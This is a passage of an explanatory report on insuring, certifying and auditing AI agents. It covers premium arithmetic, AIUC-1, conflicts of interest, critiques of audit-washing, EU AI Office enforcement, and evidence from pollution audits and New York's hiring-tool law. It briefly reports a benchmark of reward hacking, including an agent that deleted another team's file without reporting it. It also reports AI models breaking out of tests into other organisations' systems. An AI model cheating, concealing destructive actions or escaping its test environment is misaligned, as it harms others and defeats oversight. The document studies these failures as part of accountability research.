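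Insurers have been slow to pool claims data because each hopes to profit from data that its rivals lack. Major cyber insurers formed a company to pool theirs only in 2021, after many years of selling cover. Trout and colleagues argue that AI changes too fast for secret data to stay valuable, and that insurers would earn more from a larger market. That may be true of insurers as a group, but each would still do best by using the others' data and withholding its own. Trout and colleagues accept that governments will probably have to make companies disclose serious incidents.

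### Pricing the vendor's policy

An insurer starts with expected claims, then adds something for uncertainty and for its own expenses and profit:

premium = (number of claims × average cost + uncertainty loading) ÷ (1 − share for expenses and profit)

All the figures in this example are invented. The vendor's agent has a million conversations a year. In about ten of them, it makes a mistake that leads to a claim, for instance by telling a customer that the deposit on a house has gone through when it hasn't. After the deductible, each claim costs the insurer £8,000 on average, so the insurer expects to pay £80,000 a year. It adds £20,000 because next year may be worse. It also needs 20% of the premium for expenses and profit, so it divides the £100,000 total by 0.8 and charges £125,000.

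The formula in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* similarly multiplies the cost of a failure by its probability and the amount of use. It then adjusts the result for the system's safeguards, the sector and the risk that one cause will lead to many claims. The amount of use matters because a vendor whose agent has twice as many conversations should expect about twice as many claims, even if its revenue hasn't changed.

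The calculation is much harder for a new agent with no claims record. Suppose the insurer has only 5,000 realistic test conversations, in which the agent made no serious mistake. The 95% upper bound is still 600 serious mistakes per million conversations. If each led to a claim of £8,000, the insurer would pay £4.8 million a year and would have to charge £6 million.

The policy limit reduces this figure because the insurer can't pay out more than £400,000. It could then charge £500,000, but no sensible vendor would pay that for a policy that pays out at most £400,000. Ten times as many clean tests would lower the bound to 60 mistakes, which would still cost £480,000 and exceed the limit.

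The bound is deliberately pessimistic, but a more moderate estimate also exceeds the limit. If the insurer initially treated every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, 5,000 tests without a failure would lead it to expect about one mistake in 5,000 conversations. That is 200 claims a year, costing £1.6 million, or four times the limit.

The insurer also needs to estimate how many mistakes will lead to claims, since many customers never notice a mistake and others accept an apology. Suppose pooled data from similar agents showed that only one serious mistake in 50 led to a claim. The bound of 600 mistakes would then mean 12 claims costing £96,000, and the premium would be £120,000 even on the pessimistic assumption. The insurer wouldn't need a further loading for the failure rate, because the bound already includes one. In this example, learning the claim rate from shared data does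 more to make the agent insurable than running 45,000 extra tests.

### Test scores as a rating factor

A rating factor is anything an insurer uses to charge one customer more than another, such as a driver's age. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compares good test results to the airbags and anti-lock brakes that earn drivers a discount (Fortune (2025)). A factor is useful only if AI agents differ enough on it to justify different prices, and recent tests suggest that they do.

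In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests on AI models. One test measures reward hacking, or getting credit for a task by cheating instead of doing it properly. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

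InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, two Anthropic models in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The rates were 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

An insurer might cut the premium by 20% if the underlying model cheats in under 5% of runs, leave it unchanged between 5% and 25%, and raise it by 50% above that. (These bands are also invented.) The vendor would then pay £100,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra, £125,000 with Gemini 4 Neon and £187,500 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Supporters of insurance hope for this kind of pressure: the vendor could save £87,500 a year by switching from Gemini 3.8 Flash to GPT-6.2 Astra.

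The worst model cheated about 78 times as often as the best, but an insurer shouldn't charge 78 times as much to cover it. The vendor may require a person to approve every refund, so the bank's agent could be safe even if its model often cheats. Much cheating also causes no loss. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such cheating is a warning about tasks with more at stake. That is a reasonable guess, but an insurer would need claims data to check it. Trout and colleagues think general benchmarks are better for sorting applicants than for pricing a particular product, and they recommend testing the product itself to set the premium.

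Existing discounts are much smaller. Nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers take up to 25% off for excellent security. An AI insurer could start in that range and widen the gap if vendors whose models cheat more also make more claims. It shouldn't charge different prices for small differences, such as 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, because 25 scenarios are too few to tell such models apart reliably.

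Developers will also have more reason to train their models for a test once its score affects premiums. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which helps, but a developer could still train for similar tasks.

### From certificate to policy at ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs, which makes software for AI voice agents that talk to customers, announced on 11 February 2026 that it had the first insurance policy based on AIUC-1 to cover such agents (ElevenLabs (2026)). The case shows that a certificate can lead to insurance, but that outsiders may learn little about the terms.

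AIUC-1 has 51 requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Some apply only to agents with particular abilities, such as speech. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide published by ElevenLabs, describes four stages:

1. AI specialists compare the company's agents, policies and safeguards with the standard and list the gaps.
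2. The company fixes them.
3. AIUC attacks the live system with thousands of simulated conversations, modelled on real incidents, to make it invent facts, leak data or misuse its tools.
4. An auditor examines the evidence.

The process usually takes four to eight weeks, and the certificate lasts a year. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter and can update the standard as often. This schedule is far quicker than the three-year cycle for ISO/IEC 42001, and AIUC-1 also tests how the agent behaves.

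AIUC ran 5,835 tests on ElevenLabs' agents in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs says the results confirm that the agents were robust, but doesn't say how many tests they failed. If the tests were split evenly, each category had about 417, so a perfect score would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.7% in each. The real uncertainty is larger because the tests were adversarial.

According to AIUC, the certification gave insurers enough confidence to offer cover. ElevenLabs gives the example of an insurable loss caused by an agent telling a customer something false. AIUC's policies could cover incidents such as a sales agent exposing personal details or a finance assistant misquoting tax information, according to Fortune.

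The announcement doesn't name the auditor or the insurers. Schellman was the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, but it may not have audited ElevenLabs. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* describes the insurers only as "leading insurers". ElevenLabs didn't publish the premium, limit, deductible or exclusions, and AIUC's advertised maximum of $50 million may not apply to this policy.

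It is also unclear when the insurance covers companies that build agents on ElevenLabs' software. These companies can get their own certificate, and Limebear reports that the software already meets up to 75% of the requirements. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, got one in four weeks, and its engineers spent less than two hours setting up the tests. A bank that buys such a voice agent should ask whether the policy covers the bank's own agent, and whether the policy would still apply after the bank connected the agent to customers' accounts.

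### One firm for the standard, the tests and the cover

AIUC wrote the standard, runs the technical tests, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Schellman writes that AIUC also issues the certificate, but Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue it. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. If AIUC fails an applicant, it loses a certification client and perhaps an insurance customer. ElevenLabs is also a technical contributor to the standard and helps shape its requirements for voice agents.

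Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings. Applicants also choose their own auditor, a familiar weakness of paid audits, and because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", they decide which system to submit.

AIUC's founders reply that losses on agents they had certified would hurt AIUC itself. This would be a strong answer if AIUC paid the claims, but Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that a partner insurer carries the policies and that AIUC's stake consists of commission and contingent commission, a bonus that depends on how profitable the policies turn out to be.

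Suppose the certifier earns 10% of the vendor's £125,000 premium and a further 4% if claims stay low (these rates are invented). If the agent causes a £400,000 loss, the insurer loses £287,500 after collecting the premium and paying the commission. The certifier keeps its £12,500 commission and misses the £5,000 bonus. Repeated losses could still hurt the certifier later, because the insurer would stop working with it, and AIUC would then have little to sell. But a young company that needs customers may care more about this year's sales than about claims that arrive in two years.

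Combining the jobs lets whoever handles the claims quickly add a test for each new kind of failure. The partner insurer could keep that advantage and reduce the conflict by paying another firm to retest a random sample of certified agents. AIUC could also publish how many tests each agent failed. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

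### Underwriters Laboratories

The precedent most often cited for insurers' involvement in safety testing is Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Property insurers founded it in 1894, when electrical equipment was causing new kinds of fire, though they no longer fund it. UL wrote safety standards, tested products against them and certified those that passed. Insurers, shops and wholesale buyers came to look for its mark, and building codes later required certain products to carry approval from UL or a similar body.

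Trout and colleagues give the example of a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in a circuit. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and introduced a standard in 1996, and the American electrical code required the devices in 1999. Government engineers estimated that the devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, a drop of roughly 27%. The devices probably contributed, but so much else about homes and appliances changed in those 23 years that we can't tell from these figures how much.

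UL also wrote the standards, ran the tests and issued the certificates, so AIUC has a respectable precedent for combining those jobs. But UL didn't earn a commission on each insurance policy. Insurers sold the cover and paid for fire losses, so they had strong reason to want UL to be strict.

Trout and colleagues concede that AI products change much faster than electrical ones. A certified toaster stays the same after it leaves the factory, but an AI agent may change after it is certified. Taking four years to get from the first study to a legal requirement was reasonable for a circuit breaker but would be far too slow for an agent. AIUC's quarterly updates are a sensible response, although they leave little time to find out whether a new requirement prevents losses.

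Electrical fires were also easy to notice, whereas an AI agent can give plausible wrong answers for months before anyone complains. An insurer may therefore have collected several premiums before it learns that the tests missed something.

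## The case against relying on private assurance

An insurer finds out only later what its tests of an AI agent missed, and customers whom the agent misinformed have no right to see those tests. Critics think this is typical of private assurance. The companies involved choose the criteria, pay for the assessment and see the results, and everyone else has to trust them. Few of these critics object to testing AI systems, but they don't want private tests to be the main protection for people who had no part in arranging them.

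### Checking the system instead of the work

The argument predates the market for AI audits. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, tried to explain why audits had spread through British public life. Auditors can't sit in on every lesson or operation, so they check whether the school or hospital has a system for controlling its own work, with written targets and records. Power called this the "control of control". Organisations then learn to be easy to audit, which doesn't necessarily make them better at teaching or surgery.

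Power described two ways this can go wrong. In decoupling, the organisation produces records for the auditor and carries on working as before. In colonisation, staff change their work to suit the audit. Suppose the bank requires a person to approve every refund over £50, and its auditor checks that each has a reviewer's name beside it. If the reviewers click "approve" on everything, the records will satisfy the auditor even though nobody has checked the refunds. If the bank then ranks reviewers by how many refunds they clear, one who spends ten minutes phoning a customer about a suspicious refund will rank below those who just click "approve".

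This argument counts most against management certificates such as those for ISO/IEC 42001, and less against METR's work at Anthropic, where assessors read internal evidence. Power later qualified it, concluding in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019) that auditing doesn't inherently subvert value and may enhance it.

### Audit-washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu raised a similar worry about AI in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). Audit-washing means using a weak audit to make a poor system look trustworthy. The vendor might commission an audit of its agent's privacy settings and then advertise the agent as "independently audited", leaving buyers to assume that somebody had checked its answers. Such an audit can be worse than none, because buyers who would otherwise have asked questions don't. Goodman and Trehu wanted to keep audits but make any audit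 requirement specify who does the audit, what they examine, why and how.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, went further in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023), arguing that even good audits can draw attention away from larger questions, such as how much power a few companies hold. For example, auditors could correctly find that software for judging job applicants' emotions from their faces has equal error rates for men and women, without considering whether employers should use it at all. The institute's Sarah Myers West also called audits "a fairly weak foundation", because they leave under-resourced outsiders to police extremely rich companies. METR's recent funding makes that less true of frontier AI than it was in 2023, though METR is still short of staff.

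The most detailed recent evidence comes from DNA software. American forensic laboratories use it to calculate how strongly a sample from a crime scene points to a suspect. A result of 1,000 means the evidence is a thousand times more likely if the suspect contributed DNA than if a stranger did. STRmix, a leading program, has been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide, according to its makers. Before using such software, a laboratory has to test it and establish which samples it can handle, including how many people's DNA a sample can contain. A standard called ASB 018 sets out how to do this.

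Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, examined five published reports of these tests and found that all five could pass as compliant. Yet the standard's writers had wanted laboratories to restrict the software's use wherever it failed, and in these reports the laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such restrictions. They also left out details outsiders would need to check their claims. The standard allowed this because it tells laboratories to "address" or "consider" various matters, which they can do with little or no testing.

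Courts have nevertheless given weight to compliance. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the judge counted compliance in favour of letting the jury hear the software's results. But judges in two other federal cases excluded results because the samples fell outside limits set in the laboratories' own studies, so some of these studies do restrict the software's use.

Five reports are a small sample, and they don't show that the software gave wrong answers in any trial. The laboratories also tested software they wanted to use themselves, so the study is better evidence about weak standards than about paid outside auditors.

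### Who chooses the criteria

Critics make four claims against private assurance, and each needs different evidence. The first is that companies choose the criteria that bind them, which is true in several schemes. A vendor certified to ISO/IEC 42001 sets its own tolerance for wrong answers, frontier developers write their own safety frameworks, and ElevenLabs helps shape the standard that its voice agents must meet. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that industry-led standards and audits lack credibility and undermine other efforts.

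It is less clear that industry's influence makes criteria weak. ASB 018 is vague even though the body that wrote it had to follow rules on openness, balance between interests and preventing any group from dominating. Jin and colleagues warn against fitting a standard too closely to its users' existing habits, since users like flexibility. They recommend that standards specify who must do what and the minimum amount of testing, and that people other than the intended users help write them.

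Researchers could check this claim against several dozen standards. For each standard, they could calculate the share of requirements that a company can meet without running any tests, then see whether that share is higher where industry held more seats on the standards committee.

### Who learns the results

A second claim is that assurance informs buyers and investors more than the people a system harms. Certifiers report to the vendor, insurers keep what they learn private, and even a parliamentary committee couldn't get METR's unredacted report on Anthropic. A defendant facing DNA evidence has a strong reason to check the software that analyzed it, but the published report may omit the details needed to do so.

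Supporters can reasonably argue that a buyer such as the bank will protect the people it serves, because it loses customers if its agent keeps misstating fees. The argument is much weaker for an employer that buys hiring software, because rejected applicants aren't its customers and it never finds out which of them would have done the job well. The *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration’s Request for Comment* (2023) from Data & Society, an American research institute, called for structures that would create "a true democratic system of algorithmic accountability".

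This claim is the easiest to test. Researchers could find 100 people with complaints about AI systems that had passed an assessment, help them ask for the evidence, and count how many received enough to support their complaint or show that it was mistaken.

### A certificate as a defence

Critics also say that a certificate can shield a company from blame. Advocates of auditing partly agree, but see this as a benefit. Brundage and colleagues write that favourable audit evidence could help clear a company in a lawsuit and suggest that someone else, such as the user, is to blame. This protection is fair only if the auditor examined the part of the system that failed, and Connecticut's pilot limits it to those cases. California's legislators dropped the legal presumption in favour of certified developers, but a certificate can still impress a jury.

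An experiment with mock jurors could test how much a certificate influences them. All of them would read about a hospital's AI agent that told a patient with chest pain to wait until Thursday. One group would also learn that the agent had passed an audit of its privacy protections, which is irrelevant to the injury. If that group blamed the vendor noticeably less, the certificate would be reducing the vendor's blame for a failure the auditor had not checked for.

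### Private schemes in place of public rules

The remaining claim is that private schemes delay or replace public rules. *Mind the Gap*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, reports that governments rely on assurance whether or not they plan to regulate AI, even though methods for assessing systems built on large language models are immature. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems partly because the standards committees hadn't finished their work.

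However, voluntary schemes may also prepare the way for legislation by showing that outside testers and auditors can do the work. In 2024 Anthropic wanted industry, government and academia to develop outside testing gradually. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted tests to be compulsory, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813. Illinois has also made private audits compulsory for large frontier developers.

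Evidence is unlikely to settle whether private schemes discourage legislation, because nobody can observe the laws that legislators would have passed without them. Researchers could search debates for politicians who cited a voluntary scheme as a reason to wait, but those who already opposed regulation would probably have found another reason.

### What critics want instead

Critics would rather have public inspectors whom a company can neither choose nor dismiss, and who have the legal power to demand records and punish refusal. Some also want developers to show that a model is safe and get approval before releasing it. The AI Now Institute has argued that companies should have to demonstrate that their products do no harm, instead of leaving the public to discover the harm. Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval before they carry passengers. But regulators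 have decades of experience of how aircraft fail, and nobody has a comparably reliable test for a general-purpose model, so a regulator might approve dangerous models or hold back useful ones for years.

Courts decide liability after harm has occurred, so the state doesn't have to predict what will go wrong. But the vendor holds most of the evidence, so liability works better if courts can order the vendor to hand over its logs, or if the vendor has to prove that its agent was not at fault.

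Protected access would let outside researchers look for faults without the developer's permission. A developer can close the account of a researcher whose tests break its terms of use, or threaten to sue. A legal "safe harbour" would forbid this if the researcher acted in good faith and reported dangerous findings responsibly. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a way to obtain data from the largest online platforms. Similar rules for AI would cost governments little, but somebody would have to distinguish researchers testing what a model knows about weapons from people seeking weapons.

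Finally, critics want the people affected by AI systems to have a say. This could mean giving their representatives seats on the committees that write standards, paying those who can't attend as part of their job, and requiring a public body to answer complaints. Without a body that must answer complaints, the representatives could be consulted and then ignored.

### The European Commission's powers

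The EU now has public inspectors for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against the companies that develop them, wherever they are based. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains how its powers build on one another:

1. Under Article 91, the office can demand documents and information. Refusing is enough to earn a fine, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* points out.
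2. Under Article 92, if the documents don't settle the matter or the office's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give access, which can include source code.
3. Under Article 93, the office can require the developer to reduce a risk, and in an extreme case to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding.

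The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, compared with at most $1 million for each violation in California. On paper, this arrangement passes all four tests of accountability, which no private scheme does. However, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with developers the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases that dialogue can't resolve.

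The first such case may be close. After OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems, the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

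The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research and the break-ins happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers have disputed that the Act reaches that far (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules have much the same gap as California's, and even a strong public inspector can't act on the most serious incidents so far.

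### Staff, speed and borrowed inspectors

Supporters of private assurance reply that governments lack the staff for this work. Brundage and colleagues argue that private auditors can pay more and expand faster than agencies. Christoph describes the AI Office as badly under-resourced and cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

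Governments can also be slow. The Commission opened a case against the social network X within months of gaining powers under the Digital Services Act, but didn't fine the company until two years later. In that time, an AI developer may replace its main model several times. Critics of private assurance can answer that a small budget is a political choice and that an open investigation puts pressure on a company even before a fine. Christoph reports that platforms took their duties more seriously once they saw the Commission demanding information.

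The other reply is that public regulators rely on private assessors in many fields. Notified bodies check medical devices for EU governments, and the AI Office can appoint outside experts. Even the US Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei admires, lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. The 737 MAX shows the danger of this delegation. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the plane, and after two crashes killed 346 people, Congress tightened the agency's control over such delegates.

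These examples support private assessors only when a public authority supervises them, and most critics object to leaving assurance to assessors without that supervision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Merlin Stein and others to divide the work by danger and secrecy. Private auditors would run standard benchmark tests, where the volume of work is high and little is secret, while public auditors with security clearance would assess critical risks. This would use scarce officials where a mistake would do most harm. But it requires knowing in advance which models are dangerous, and routine tests may be the first to reveal that.

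### Making assurance a profession

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, studied what would turn AI assurance into a profession. For the report *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in the field or know it well. Established professions train and examine their members and hold them to a code of conduct, and some have legally protected titles. A member who signs a false report can lose the right to practise, whereas an AI assessor who does so may lose only a client.

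The interviewees agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, an understanding of the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each. They were also divided over who should certify assessors and over standards, which give assessors a clear task but can stop them from looking beyond it. Some doubted that certificates would make assurance much more effective. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for assessors, so that somebody qualified to assess a bank's loan model isn't assumed to understand social media. They also want the industry to develop an ethical culture, because no standard covers every situation.

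Under a stricter definition of independence than ISO/IEC's, an auditor who has a contract with the company being audited is a second party. A third party has no such contract, perhaps because a government appointed it. By that definition, nearly all the certifiers who award ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are second parties. Training wouldn't make them independent, since a well-qualified auditor can still fear losing a client.

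Groves and colleagues advise the assurance industry to explain how its work serves clients' business needs, such as revenue, as well as accountability. This advice is realistic when governments are reluctant to regulate, but it supports the critics' claim that assurance mainly serves those who buy it. A professional body could partly correct this by accepting complaints from anyone. A tenant misled by a letting agency's AI system could then report an assessor who had carelessly approved it. The body could strike off the assessor, but it would have no power over the system's vendor.

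## Do auditors paid by the audited company tell the truth, and do audits change conduct?

An assessor who fears losing a client might pass a bad system. The cleanest test of whether assessors do this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor. The auditor measures a plant's smoke and waste water three times a year and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, the regulator recertified auditors every two years, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to practise. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anybody checked the work.

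Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly put 233 of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 on average, which was less than it cost to take all the measurements properly.
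3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, while the engineers found that 59% were. Auditors had placed 73% of the dust readings in a narrow band just below the limit, but the engineers found only 19% there. A reading just below the limit keeps the client out of trouble and is more believable than a very low one.

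Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more pollution at plants where the new rules applied. So the drop in false reports probably came from the rules rather than from honest firms signing up for the experiment. However, the estimate for these firms alone is less precise after adjusting for the plants' actual pollution.

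Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations some six months after the last audits. Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's focus on extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

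The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, but something else could have changed at the same time.

### From chimneys to chatbots

The finding about incentives should also apply to AI, because an AI vendor can replace an auditor who displeases it. The method of catching false reports may apply too. For example, if dozens of vendors promise an error rate below 1% and most of their audits report 0.9%, someone should repeat the tests, because results clustered just below the limit may be false.

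Repeating an audit of an AI system is harder than measuring a chimney's emissions twice. Two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings, but two teams testing a customer-service agent will write different questions. A fair re-check would have to use the same version of the agent, repeat some of the first auditor's questions and add new ones. Otherwise the first auditor could blame any disagreement on the questions.

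Random assignment also needs a supply of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a few organisations can examine a frontier developer from the inside. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as auditors of frontier AI do. They also raised the money for the central pool themselves, which left open who would pay for a permanent one. The regulator in Gujarat could cut off a plant's electricity, a power that few recipients of AI audit reports have.

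### Who applies for a seal

Audits were mandatory for plants in Gujarat. When certification is voluntary, the companies that apply may differ from those that don't. A certificate can attract less trustworthy companies, because a dubious website, for example, gains more from a badge of trustworthiness than a famous one does.

Edelman, in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this on TRUSTe, the best-known seller of privacy seals for websites in the 2000s. Edelman took more than 500,000 leading sites and looked up each one in the records of SiteAdvisor, a service that used automated tests to find untrustworthy sites. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman reports that 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. A visitor who relied on the seal would have done worse than one who ignored it. (Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's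 advisory board.)

Edelman (2006) partly blamed fees, since certifiers earned money for each seal they issued but not for refusing one. TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before certification. But a certifier can reject 12% of applicants and still approve a group of sites that is worse than average if enough bad sites apply. A better defence is that TRUSTe certified how sites handled personal data, which is only part of what makes a site trustworthy, although visitors saw a seal with "trust" in its name.

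A rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and did better in Edelman's data, so adverse selection isn't inevitable. It is most likely where bad applicants can pass easily. For example, a vendor with an unreliable agent could pass if the certifier never tested the agent.

The evidence on management system certificates is more favourable. David Levine and Michael Toffel, in *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), followed nearly 1,000 Californian companies and compared those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that didn't. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Well-run companies may have been more eager to get the certificate, and matching can reduce that bias but not rule it out. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic structure, so the study gives some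 reason to expect certified vendors to be better businesses, but much less reason to expect their products to hurt fewer people.

### The breast implants nobody opened

An honest auditor can also miss a fraud by looking in the wrong place. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system under EU law. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV staff visited PIP eight times, always with notice, and never tested the implants or examined the company's business records. By the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

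Invoices would have shown how much medical gel PIP was buying. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to inspect devices, check business records or make unannounced visits, though they had to act on signs that something was wrong. EU law now requires unannounced visits to medical device makers.

PIP paid its certifier but also deceived it, so the case is poor evidence that payment corrupts auditors and much better evidence about audit methods. An AI vendor that knows the date of an audit can prepare a more careful version of its agent for that day. Only the upper two of the four AI Assurance Levels include much protection against a client that lies.

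### Computing an impact ratio in New York

New York City has run the longest trial of compulsory audits for AI. Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores job applicants. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, the employer has published information about the audit, and candidates have received notice. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

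The audit consists mostly of calculating impact ratios. Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women for an interview, so the selection rates are 30% and 21%. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, which gives an impact ratio of 1.00 for men and 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70 for women. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations, such as Hispanic women.

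Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool. Other laws still forbid discrimination, however, and a rejected candidate's lawyer may use the published figure as evidence.

The ratio can suggest a problem that isn't there or miss one that is. With 100 men and 100 women instead of 1,000 of each, the same rates could easily arise by chance. A tool that picked candidates by tossing a coin would score close to 1.00, because the audit doesn't examine whether the tool finds good employees. The city's rules also let an employer rely on an audit of several employers' pooled data, as long as its own data are included. If nine other employers each invited 30% of men and 29% of women, pooling them equally with the first would give a ratio of 0.94, which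 the first employer could publish as its result.

The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped build or use the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The employer may still choose and pay the auditor.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents in early 2024. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

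The other 373 may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, reports that officials narrowed the law's scope late in the drafting. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

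The same discretion may explain why nearly all the published audits they found reported ratios above 0.80. An employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.70 can tell its recruiters to treat the tool's score as one factor among several and conclude that the law no longer applies. The public would then see mainly the good results, even if every auditor told the truth.

Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They note that even some auditors who had done this work said the audits weren't full evaluations of hiring tools.

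The New York State Comptroller then examined the city's enforcement and called it "ineffective" in a review published in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city relied heavily on complaints, but a candidate who never learns that software rejected them has no reason to complain. Some of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline did not reach the right department, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

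Each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation, with a penalty of $500 for the first and up to $1,500 for each later one. A year of unaudited use could in theory cost about $546,500, but enforcement was weak because violators were unlikely to be caught.

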